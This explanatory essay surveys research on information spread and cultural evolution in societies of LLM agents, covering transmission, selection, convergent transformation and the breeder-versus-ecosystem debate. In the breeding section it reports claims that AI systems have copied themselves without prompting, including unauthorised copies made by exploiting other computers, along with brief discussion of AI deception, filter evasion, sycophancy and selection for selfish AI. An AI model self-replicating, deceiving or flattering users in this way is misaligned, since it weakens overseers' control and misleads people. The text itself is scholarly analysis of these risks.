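# Information diffusion and cultural evolution in societies of LLM agents

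## What LLM agents are and what cultural evolution requires

Information diffusion and cultural evolution in societies of LLM agents is a field of research on groups of programs that run on large language models (LLMs) and read one another's output. News and words can spread from agent to agent in these groups, and the agents can develop shared habits that no programmer wrote into them. The field grew after 2023, when the Smallville simulation put LLM agents in a small virtual town, and it now includes groups of agents operating outside the laboratory. The central dispute is whether agent societies already evolve culture. Some researchers hold that they do, while others hold that the agents look alike mostly because they share a model and repeat what people once wrote. Judging the evidence requires knowing how one agent can acquire something from another and what must happen in a group for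 it to count as evolution.

### Inside an agent

A large language model takes a text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets during training. An LLM agent is such a model plus ordinary code around it. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out any action specified in the output, and starts the next round with the result. The text the model is processing at any moment is its context. A typical context contains standing instructions (who the agent is and what it is for), messages from people or other agents, results from tools such as a web browser, and passages from the agent's memory, which is usually a file or a database.

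The model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model's parameters. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because its harness pastes the earlier turns into each new prompt. Agents that appear to learn from experience work similarly. In Reflexion, one of the designs in the textbook, the model writes a note on why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. The harness stores the note, and the lesson is lost if the note is deleted.

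An agent with a frozen model, one whose parameters stay fixed during use, can change its behaviour only through what enters its context. However, the same context can produce different outputs because models usually pick among likely continuations partly at random, so one unusual word is poor evidence that an agent has learned anything. A developer can also replace the model or rewrite the harness, which may quickly shift the behaviour of every agent that depends on it. Updating the parameters while the agent works is possible in principle, and efficient methods exist, but van Duijn and colleagues judge it too slow for most applications.

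The context has a limited size, so harnesses cut old text, compress it, or fetch only what seems relevant. Whatever they leave out no longer affects the agent. An engineer who chooses a memory design therefore also chooses, perhaps unintentionally, how long an agent retains what it picks up from its neighbours.

### Four routes between agents

A trait, in the study of culture, is anything that one individual can copy from another, such as a word, a story, a strategy, a habit or a tool. Among LLM agents a trait can travel by four routes:

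- A message: an agent writes "see you at Clock Yard", and the agent that reads it uses the name in its reply.
- A lasting artefact, meaning a text, file or tool that stays in the environment after its maker has gone: an agent writes "Clock Yard" on a shared map, and an agent that starts up a week later reads the map.
- Inherited instructions: an agent launches a helper and copies its own standing orders, place names included, into the helper's.
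- Training on other agents' output: a developer trains a new model on the group's chat logs, and the new model writes "Clock Yard" with no mention of it in its context.

Training is the only one of these that changes the model. It can work together with artefacts, as it does in POLIS. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes this system, which is built from small models of one to four billion parameters. The models propose solutions to mathematical problems and check one another's work. A solution that every other model approves can enter a shared store, and once the store has accumulated 1,024 approved solutions, each model trains on them. When Zhuang removed one part at a time, average accuracy fell from 54.8 per cent to 49.6 without the shared store and to 45.5 without the training step, so training contributed more to accuracy than the store did in this system.

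A person can imitate any of these routes by seeding, which means planting the content in the agents directly. If an owner types the same nickname into the instructions of ten agents, all ten will use it, and a log of their conversations may look just like the spread of a fashion. Their agreement is no evidence that any of them learned the nickname from another.

### What counts as cultural evolution

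The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the modern theory of cultural evolution to two books of the 1980s, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman and the other, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, by Boyd and Richerson (1985). Both pairs applied mathematical tools from population biology to learning. In this approach, culture is a second channel of inheritance alongside genes, and the aim is to explain how the shares of different cultural variants in a population change as individuals learn from one another.

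Richerson and Boyd later defined culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from members of their own species by teaching, imitation and the like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) calls this definition fairly typical of the field, though it notes that nobody has defined "information" very well. The reference to species needs adjusting for software. It is harder to decide what counts as learning from others. Joseph Henrich, whom the same entry quotes, counts any learning that others influence as social learning. By that standard, nearly everything an LLM agent does is socially learned, since its model learned from human writing. Claims about agent societies need a narrower definition, in which social learning is a change in what an agent knows or does that another agent's behaviour or products have caused.

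Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, separate three reasons why individuals differ. They may have inherited different genes, met different environments, or learned different things from others, and only the last kind of difference is cultural. For LLM agents, different underlying models correspond roughly to different genes, and different instructions and tasks to different environments. Differences that remain after accounting for both may be cultural. Boyd and Richerson add that culture needs persistence as well as transmission, so an individual has to keep what it learned until another can learn it. For an agent with a frozen model, the trait must stay in the context, or come back into it from memory, when the agent next writes something that others will read.

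Selection is a further claim. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable. He did not specify a mechanism of inheritance and wrote that it could be cultural. The usual summary today (variation, heredity, differential reproduction) is closer to a version that Lewontin published in 1980. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains that this version is better because the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. For example, if tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects anyone's success.

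Godfrey-Smith argues that heredity in this sense does not require perfect copying; offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. He also quotes a stricter formula by the biologist John Endler, in which the resemblance must be partly independent of "common environmental effects". This requirement is awkward for LLM agents because two agents that share a model and a set of instructions will resemble each other whether or not either has copied anything.

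Even outside AI research, scholars still disagree about whether selection is a good way to think about culture. Lewontin himself, writing with Joseph Fracchia in 1999, denied that culture has any real counterpart to biological reproduction and natural selection. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, argues that practices can become well adapted without selection. Much work in the field claims only that how common traits are at one time helps explain how common they are at the next. A group of agents could meet that standard without any selection.

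The most demanding claim is that culture accumulates. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the competing definitions and found four requirements common to them:

1. An individual changes its behaviour or makes something new.
2. Others take up the change by social learning.
3. The change improves performance on some measure that stands in for genetic or cultural fitness.
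4. These steps repeat, so that one improvement follows another.

Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this doesn't meet the four core criteria because the habit doesn't change afterward. Fashions in first names don't meet them either, because the names change without getting better. Homing pigeons do meet them. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, researchers let a bird learn a route, paired it with a naive bird, and then repeatedly replaced the more experienced member of the pair. After five such generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown alone or in fixed pairs. Human technology also meets a set of extended criteria: later inventions depend on earlier ones, lineages branch and recombine, people find new uses for old tools, and inventions create new needs. Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that these extended criteria, more than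 the core four, account for the success of our species.

### One nickname, four histories

Agreement in a group is easy to observe but hard to interpret. Suppose ten agents in a simulated town keep meeting in an unnamed yard behind the library, where a clock hangs on the wall. A week later, all ten call it "Clock Yard".

The ten agents may have agreed independently. They all run on one model and have read the same description of the place, so "Clock Yard" may be the model default, meaning what the model would write without having seen any other agent's output. If so, ten agents in ten separate towns would also arrive at it. This is possible even if the agents exchanged messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who eats a slice of Victoria sponge, likes it, and goes home to bake one from a recipe they already knew. The first cake prompted the second, but the second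 baker did not learn the recipe from the first. Similarly, reading "Clock Yard" may prompt an agent to write a name it could already have produced without the message.

Now suppose the agents began with different names, including "Heron Yard" and "Library Yard". Whenever an agent needs a name, it copies one from an earlier message chosen at random, so a name that appears in three out of ten messages has a 30% chance of being used next. This is called neutral copying because no name has an inherent advantage. Some names still spread and others disappear by chance, and a group of ten will probably soon be left with only one. The mathematics of this process is well understood, which makes it a useful baseline. Here the agents have learned from one another, but a different name might well win if the week started over.

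The name may also have changed as agents passed it on. One agent writes "the yard where the clock stopped", the next shortens it to "Stopped Clock Yard", and another shortens that to "Clock Yard", which later agents leave unchanged. A chain that starts from "the courtyard with the dead clock" ends at the same name. "Clock Yard" is then a cultural attractor, a form towards which a trait drifts as agents repeatedly pass it on and alter it. The drift may reflect the model's habits or some plain fact about the yard, and researchers can measure it by comparing chains with different starting points. When agents share a model, the attractor will often be the same as the model's default, so a group that has drifted to a name can be mistaken for one that agreed on it from the start.

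Selection would look different. If the library has two yards, agents who hear "Library Yard" might sometimes wait in the wrong one, miss the meeting, and stop using the name. Agents who hear "Clock Yard" find the right place and keep using that name, so it spreads to all ten agents even if only two used it at first. If the second yard were removed, "Clock Yard" should lose its advantage. Selection can also favor a name for reasons other than usefulness, since agents might repeat it more often because it is short or funny.

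Real groups can mix all of these, and two mixtures are especially easy to misread. If agents prefer whichever name is already most common, a conformist bias, a name that gains an early lead by luck becomes the norm and can seem to have won on merit. Copying errors that consistently run in one direction, which biologists call mutation bias, can look like selection because "Clock Yard" becomes more common either way. Under mutation bias, agents retell "Stopped Clock Yard" as "Clock Yard", whereas under selection they stop retelling it. The Price equation, an accounting identity from population genetics, measures the two effects separately.

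### What the evidence has to show

The direct test of whether a trait came from another agent is to change what the agents read. If an experimenter plants the name "Heron Yard" in one agent's messages and the others then use it more often than isolated agents do, the name has spread from that agent to the others. Isolated agents provide a baseline that research on people lacks. Mesoudi and Thornton observe that nobody can find out what a naive person would invent, because participants arrive at the laboratory with knowledge from their culture. A model isn't naive either, but a researcher can run it alone a thousand times to measure what it produces by default.

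To count as persistent, the name should still be in use after the original message has dropped out of the context, and preferably after new agents have replaced the ones that coined it. An agent repeating a word from the message just above is very little evidence of persistence.

A popular trait counts as favoured only if agents copied or kept it more than its existing share would predict, and if the surplus did not come from other variants turning into it.

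Showing improvement requires a stated measure of performance and more than one round of gains. It also requires a comparison with a lone agent. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) state in *Cultural evolution* that, at a minimum, the individual and the group must have the same task and equivalent time. Even then, if the group does better, the result is ambiguous, because working together can speed up learning without extending what an individual could eventually learn. To tell whether the group learned more than an individual could or only learned faster, researchers would have to give the lone agent far more time than the group had.

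## The case that agent societies already evolve culture

There are three ways to argue that LLM agents already evolve culture, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some researchers apply Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI agents. Others could draw on a school of anthropology which holds that culture needs neither faithful copying nor selection. A third group points out that machines already take part in the evolution of human culture, so the claim doesn't depend on first finding a separate machine society.

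### Variation, transmission and selection

The most direct argument comes from Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They adopt Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture and reason roughly as follows:

1. Culture evolves wherever ideas or behaviours vary, individuals pass them on, and some spread more readily than others.
2. LLM agents vary, because they run on different models and people prompt them differently.
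3. Traits pass from one agent to another through the context, or from an earlier model to a later one.
4. Some traits will spread more than others, because users and developers will favour the agents that do their jobs best.
5. LLM agents in real use will therefore undergo cultural evolution.

Cultural evolution does not require exact copying. Vallinder and Hughes note that cultural transmission tolerates larger changes than genetic transmission, and that intelligent agents often do the selecting. Their simulation, a donation game, discards the poorer half of the agents after each generation. They suggest that similar selection could happen in practice when a user sees that other people's agents do better and switches, or when a company replaces an underperforming prompt or model.

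Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, had already made a wider argument that also covers AI systems that never exchange messages. Hendrycks counts almost any influence of one generation on the next as retention, including copying code and training a new model from scratch on an old dataset. One of the paper's examples is web browsers, which do not reproduce but whose designs still spread or die out. Chrome spread because people liked its features, and Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome.

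Hendrycks argues that selection comes from competition, because companies and armies adopt whichever AI works best and those that fall behind copy the leaders. He also argues that the winning systems will tend to be selfish, meaning they will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. One can accept that AI systems evolve without accepting that they will tend to be selfish. Hendrycks also allows that global coordination could prevent the competition and therefore the selection.

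### Why selection carries the most weight

Variation is easy to establish, since two different prompts will produce it, but by Boyd and Richerson's test, differences that come only from prompts or models are not yet cultural. Transmission is also becoming easier to show. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave each of five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions to work out from a limited number of test points. The prompt mentioned a message board but did not mention other agents or ask for cooperation, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. Models from all five companies posted messages anyway, although several models stayed silent. When the agents shared all eight functions, the board raised the average score of Google's Argon 4 from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect,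 but only three of the thirteen models gained much. Agents also tended to post more when their tasks overlapped more, as theories of human social learning predict. This is good evidence for transmission, but each group lasted for only one task, so the experiment could not show inheritance over generations.

Variation and transmission alone could produce nothing more than neutral copying, so the argument also needs its selection premise. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, that premise is partly a forecast about what customers and companies will do. It also has a gap, because the transmission they describe includes ideas passing between agents, but the selection they describe acts on whole agents. Suppose a company drops its booking assistants because a rival's are cheaper. Any bargaining habit those assistants had picked up from one another disappears with them, even though the habit didn't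 cause the loss. For the habit to evolve by selection, it must affect how well its carriers do or how readily others copy it, and new agents must be able to acquire it.

Two simulations show what filling this gap could involve. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each choose a language model and a general attitude for their assistant. Users who do badly tend to imitate those who do better, and occasional random changes keep the population from settling permanently on one choice. Here people do the copying, and they copy a choice of product. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the agents themselves propose norms in ordinary language and vote on them, and the system broadcasts the winner to the whole group. That is selection among cultural traits, but the researchers wrote the vote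 into the program. *TerraLingua* (2026) distinguishes extrinsic evolution, where somebody imposes selection from outside, from intrinsic evolution, where selection arises from the system's own workings.

Boudry and Friederich make this argument against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that a process can meet them and still be only marginally Darwinian. AI developers borrow features from one another's systems, redesign large parts at once and have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want, such as docility, so even intense competition among breeders need not make the animals aggressive. They do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision.

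A more recent paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry also focuses on who controls reproduction. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

I think the domestication reply weakens the prediction of selfishness more than it weakens the claim about culture. Vallinder and Hughes never said that selection had to be blind, and human culture involves a great deal of foresight.

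Foresight does make selection harder to detect, because when agents can improve things deliberately, steady improvement in a group is weak evidence that selection among traits caused it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mathematical populations that start out identical and face a changed environment. In the Darwinian population, each individual's behaviour is fixed, so the best behaviour spreads only as its carriers multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if it starts out rare. In the Lamarckian population, individuals learn and pass on what they learned, and the delay no longer depends on how rare the behaviour was at first. In the agent-directed population, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, which is the fastest of the three methods when learning works well enough. The paper opens with the example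 of a system of roughly 10,000 agents that, as OpenAI announced in September 2026, produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on the promising ones.

### Culture without faithful copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his followers hold that people rebuild what they hear more than they copy it, and that traditions last because people tend to rebuild them the same way each time. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, call this the Parisian school, in contrast to the Californian school, which emphasises social learning and selection.

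Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, turned this view into a formal model. Their central concept is convergent transformation, in which one item causes the production of another whose form tends to differ from the first in a non-random way. English words that enter Hawaiian, for instance, change to fit Hawaiian sounds, so that "r" becomes "l". The model works like this:

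1. Scatter 100 items at random over a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Each axis stands for a feature, such as the size or width of an arrowhead.
2. For each item in the next generation, choose an input from the present one. Under random sampling, any item will do. Under biased sampling, draw two and use the one nearer the centre of the square, which amounts to selection with the centre as the fittest form.
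3. Place the new item some distance from its input. Under random transformation, the step is usually small and can go in any direction, like a copying error; a parameter *k* sets its maximum length. Under convergent transformation, the length is a random number between 0 and 2*d*, where *d* is the input's distance from the centre, and the direction tends towards the centre.
4. Discard the old generation and repeat.

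An unusual input, 0.8 from the centre, can therefore change by as much as 1.6, while a more typical one, 0.1 from the centre, can change by at most 0.2.

Acerbi and colleagues judged stability by how far the population's average position moved and how widely the items spread around it. With random sampling and small copying errors, the population looked stable from one step to the next but drifted over the long run, even when *k* was only 0.01. Adding selection stopped the drift. Convergent transformation with random sampling also produced a stable population, with both measures falling towards zero, even though no item was more likely to be chosen than any other and copying was not faithful.

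A second version mixed convergent transformation with ordinary copying. Accurate copying strengthened the convergence, because items that had come near the centre were more likely to stay there.

This means that LLM agents that reshape texts could plausibly have culture. An agent that summarises a story or combines two stories may copy poorly, but a stable shared form can still result if agents' changes tend in one direction. Perez and colleagues saw a possible case in a chain of 50 agents. On this view, the direction can come from habits the model acquired in training, since Acerbi and colleagues list the learner's own dispositions, beliefs and skills among the possible causes of convergence. But they require the earlier item to help cause the later one, so ten isolated agents that all wrote the same story would not qualify.

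The model is only a proof of concept. It shows that convergence can stabilise a population, but it doesn't show that this happens among agents, and the modellers chose the point of convergence themselves. It also explains stability but not improvement. Acerbi and colleagues say that real traditions keep changing because many influences act on them and the mix varies. Agents that share a model and a prompt have a less varied mix of influences, so they would probably settle quickly and then change little.

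### Machines inside human culture

In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. They focus on human culture rather than a society of agents, and argue that machines already affect its variation, transmission and selection.

Their clearest example of new variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. Researchers later used another superhuman program to grade professional games and found that the quality of human decisions had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly. Players had learned from the machine and built on what they learned, since some of their new moves differed both from older human play and from AlphaGo's.

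Chatbots transmit culture by passing on what people have written, and recommendation systems affect cultural selection by determining what people see. People also select among machines. Human raters choose between a model's answers in one common training method, and customers later choose between models. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) restate this argument in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and stress the resulting feedback loop, in which the models people favour interact with people at scale and so shape the culture that produces the next preferences.

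This argument considerably weakens the complaint that LLM agents only repeat human material. Brinkmann and colleagues count this repetition as transmission, so a chatbot that does it is already part of cultural evolution. But they also list Gutenberg's press among earlier inventions that transformed transmission, and nobody thinks that printing presses had a culture of their own. The argument therefore shows that machines change human culture, but not that agents can sustain traditions among themselves.

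### Where the arguments conflict

Alberto Acerbi co-wrote both *Machine Culture* and the model of convergence, and Vallinder and Hughes present their experiment as an application of Brinkmann and colleagues' framework. Despite these connections, the arguments differ on what would count as success. If a group of agents drifts to a stable wording that helps nobody, it has culture on the attraction view but has not shown the selection that Vallinder and Hughes require. Vallinder and Hughes also treat users as part of the environment that selects agents, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues treat people and machines as contributors to the same culture.

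Experimenters can tell selection from attraction in a case like "Clock Yard" by adding a neutral condition, in which success has no effect on what gets passed on. A name that spread through selection should then lose its advantage, while groups should still converge on an attractor. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition for this reason, noting that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out mutation bias in their results.

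A third version of Acerbi and colleagues' model gives two more ways to tell selection from convergent transformation. They started all the items in one corner of the square and watched them move to the centre. Under selection, the population moved gradually, and new items differed from their inputs by about the same amount throughout. Under convergent transformation, it jumped, with large differences at first and very small ones later. They also compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations settled sooner under selection, but size made no evident difference under convergent transformation. An experimenter could run both comparisons on LLM agents, since changing the number of agents is easy.

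The results may still be ambiguous. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) discusses the rise of portraits whose subjects look straight at the viewer. Painters may have copied the most successful portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze, or each painter may have adopted an older style and made the gaze more direct. The answer can depend on whether one counts portraits or painters. An agent that reads five messages and writes a clearer sixth raises the same problem, because one analyst may say it picked the best message and another may say it transformed all five.

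The continuity argument implies that observers should look at records of what people did before and after they encountered machine output, as in the study of Go. Such clean comparisons are rare. Brinkmann and colleagues say that separating the influence of algorithms from that of institutions and ordinary social learning is an open challenge, and this gets harder as people and machines increasingly draw on each other's texts when they write.

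## The case that a shared model and human sources explain the patterns

A sceptic can accept every pattern researchers have observed in agent societies and still deny that the agents have a culture. On this view, agents behave alike because they run on the same model, the things they share came from people, and people decide which agents stay in use. These claims are independent, so a group of agents might really pass things on even if all of it is human material that the group's owners chose.

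### Agreement without contact

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) contains the sceptic's best examples. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 30 agents on one model start building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a code branch (a separate line of work) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group of agents to make something impressive, over half of them built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

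Among people, a coincidence like the story title would suggest plagiarism, because two people working separately would rarely make the same odd choice. That inference fails for agents running on the same model. Anthropic explains that if their contexts and harnesses also match, the agents will tend to act alike even when they have a vast range of options. Randomness in the model's output does not prevent this, because one continuation may be far more likely than the others.

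Similarity alone is therefore not evidence for or against transmission. Isolated agents can provide a baseline if they receive the same context as the group members, minus anything that came from other agents. Suppose 60 per cent of them choose "mvp-game-loop", an invented figure that matches the 18 out of 30. In groups of 30 agents that never copy, the average number using the name would then be 18, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 2.7, so nearly all groups should have between 12 and 24. If agents tend to copy whatever is common, some groups should end up close to 30, and a few close to zero because another name took an early lead. Distinguishing these cases requires counts from more than one group.

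Isolating agents means closing indirect channels as well as blocking messages. Anthropic also ran a pricing game between sellers with identical costs. Every direct channel was closed, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny because they could read them on a public listings board.

Comparing separate groups is not enough either, because two groups of agents that end up with the same name may each have reached it partly by copying. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes experiments in which large groups of people invented a shared vocabulary for unfamiliar things. Weak biases in individual judgement were enough to predict the categories a group would settle on, even though its members differed considerably. A better control is to show each agent the messages from a different run of the same task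 and see whether it follows them.

Anthropic's examples also come from conditions that favour agreement. Agents in real use will have different backgrounds, and not all will run on Claude, so Anthropic expects them to vary more, though still much less than people would in the same situation. In one experiment, though, Anthropic's own agents diverged. It gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum for coordinating. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. A shared model cannot explain that division of labour by itself. The agents may have learned from the forum what others were doing, or they may have diverged as each one's context filled with different code. Anthropic also ran other agents independently, but it told them in advance where to search, so the comparison does not isolate the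 effect of the forum.

### Whose culture is it?

Even perfect evidence that agents transmit culture would not show whose culture it is. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) report in *Technohybridism* that Farrell and colleagues compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies reorganise what many people know or want so that others can use it. A price, for example, condenses the decisions of buyers and sellers who never meet. Evans makes the same point with Guilbeault and colleagues, arguing that AI systems are better modelled this way than as humanlike minds.

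Applied to agent societies, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model learned its regularities from text that people wrote.
2. Agents that run on it will therefore produce familiar greetings, jokes, rules and creeds whenever their context resembles a community.
3. If these things spread through the group, the human record explains their content, and the people who set up the group explain much of the rest.
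4. Nothing remains for a culture of the agents' own to explain.

People can also supply the content more directly, as some owners of agents did on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

A trait that agents coined and that appears nowhere in the training data would refute the claim that agents only repeat what people wrote. It would not rule out the shared model as the source, because a phrase can be missing from the training data and still be a model default. "The Cartographer's Last Commission" may be an example, since a model can combine familiar words into the same new title repeatedly.

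Existing human writing can also help predict ideas that nobody has yet written down. Guilbeault and colleagues cite work in which researchers used a language model trained on older text to simulate political partisans, and could forecast the arguments that real partisans would make in later crises. They also cite research that uses scientific publications to predict which discoveries independent scientists will make almost simultaneously. An agent's new idea may likewise be one that human culture was already leading to.

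Dates also matter, because people no longer write all the text that models learn from. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A word that agents coin one year may be in the next year's training data, and a new model could then use it without any contact with those agents. To trace a coined word, researchers need a dated record of its first use and agents whose models finished training before that date.

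A name would pass these tests if isolated agents never produced it and other agents used it only after seeing it. Researchers could look for one among the coined names on a public wiki. Finding one would show that agents can start a tradition as well as pass one on. It would not refute the whole technology view, because Guilbeault and colleagues expect AI systems to have "their own emergent dynamics", just as markets produce prices that nobody chose. The remaining disagreement would largely be about which emergent patterns to call "culture".

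The argument is also too strict if it requires content with no human source. People build new words out of old ones, and a child who retells a fairy tale from a book passes on culture without inventing any of it. A trait's origin is separate from how it spread, so showing that a story has a human source does not show that each agent got it directly from the model.

### Breeding or blind selection

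The sceptic's remaining claim is that people do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich, who answered Hendrycks by comparing AI development with domestication, base this claim on who controls reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because breeders decide which ones have puppies, and dogs that regain control of their mating have gone feral. By this criterion AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with variations and competing in the wild.

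Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's minimal conditions cover both breeding and blind selection, in which no one chooses the outcome. Boudry and Friederich argue that the prediction of selfish AI depends on blind selection. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction. They draw the same distinction in human culture, where habits that people copy without thinking evolve fairly blindly, but people have partly domesticated the traditions they write down and deliberately improve, such as legal systems.

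In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios make much the same distinction, but they doubted that breeding would keep people safe. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's news release, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, their main reason was that farmers bred animals for traits that did not weaken human control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may weaken it. They also warned that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours the systems best able to escape, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

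Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength, and that the programs are no harder to control even though they far outplay grandmasters. The example is not very reassuring, because a chess program can affect only the game, while an agent may be able to run code and send messages.

The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many people counts as breeding. Müller and his co-authors objected that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and the result, they wrote, "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answered that this is still breeding, since thousands of people, often without a plan, produced medieval crops and dog breeds. He also argued that when many people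 with varied aims shape AI systems, the systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

Müller and his co-authors then argued that a company may select for docility, but after release platforms may select for engagement and attackers for the ability to evade filters. Boudry agreed that this could do harm. He blamed the people doing the selecting and compared them to tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive.

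Boudry condensed these answers into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, made four main points:

- Breeders of increasingly complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- Deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training.
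- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and some have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. This is not yet a result of evolution, but it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.
- Because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should act before the evidence is conclusive.

Boudry answered most of this in *What Does AI Want?*. Breeders worked from outward traits for millennia without knowing any genetics. Deception evolves when it helps the deceiver leave more copies, but a deployed model leaves no more copies by deceiving someone, so its apparent deception is an imitation of human text. Boudry also argues that precaution does harm, citing the opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The answer omits the self-copying experiments, which are the most direct evidence that an ecosystem scenario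 could be near. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and had earlier called it plausible that some would eventually get loose. Both sides therefore regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous and disagree mainly about how close it is.

The claim that a model gains nothing by deceiving someone is weaker than it looks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI is selected for usefulness, and even for sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing its users. The paper also warns that sycophantic chatbots can confirm people in unrealistic beliefs. If customers prefer a flattering model and its developer makes the next one similar, misleading people helps sycophancy survive, even though people do all the selecting.

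In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. Ramsey and Tao (2026) titled their reply *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* groups that reply with Hendrycks and with Müller and his co-authors, as warnings that AI may start to evolve in uncontrolled ways. If Ramsey and Tao's title is right, Boudry and Friederich could be right about selfishness without having shown that evolving AI is safe. The simulated market illustrates this possibility, because its agents became less accurate when the rules rewarded only brevity.

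This exchange has the same gap as Vallinder and Hughes's argument when applied to culture, because it mostly concerns the selection of whole AI systems, not of the traits that pass between them. A dog breeder can control every mating without controlling what the dogs learn from each other. The breeding argument can explain the patterns inside an agent society only if people also control which traits agents copy and keep, for example by writing the agents' instructions or deleting what they dislike.

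Selection can be deliberate even without human control. Boudry and Friederich allow that advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, much as the individuals in Lo and Zhao's agent-directed population test their own variants and choose among them.

### Where the two views predict different results

The two views often explain the same observation equally well, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change something and observe how the agents respond. Traits that models rarely produce on their own are the most informative, because sharing a model would produce little agreement on them.

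| What the experimenter changes | If a shared model and human choices explain the pattern | If the agents have a culture |
|---|---|---|
| Runs each agent alone, with the same task | Agents stay about as alike as they were in the group | Agents become less alike |
| Restarts the group many times | The same names and habits keep returning | Arbitrary choices differ from group to group |
| Mixes several models in one group | Agents resemble others on the same model | Agents also resemble the ones whose output they read |
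| Introduces an unusual habit through one agent | The habit fades once the original message has left the context | Agents keep the habit and newcomers acquire it |
| Removes human instructions and choices about what spreads | The habits stop spreading | Some habits still spread, and may spread more than others |

The second row is not evidence against every version of the affirmative case, because groups that drift to a cultural attractor should also reach the same form each time. But if passing a text along produces the form, it should emerge over several retellings, with each version depending on the one before it. If the model's default produces the form, an agent that has never seen an earlier version should write it at the first attempt.

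## Does information travel from agent to agent?

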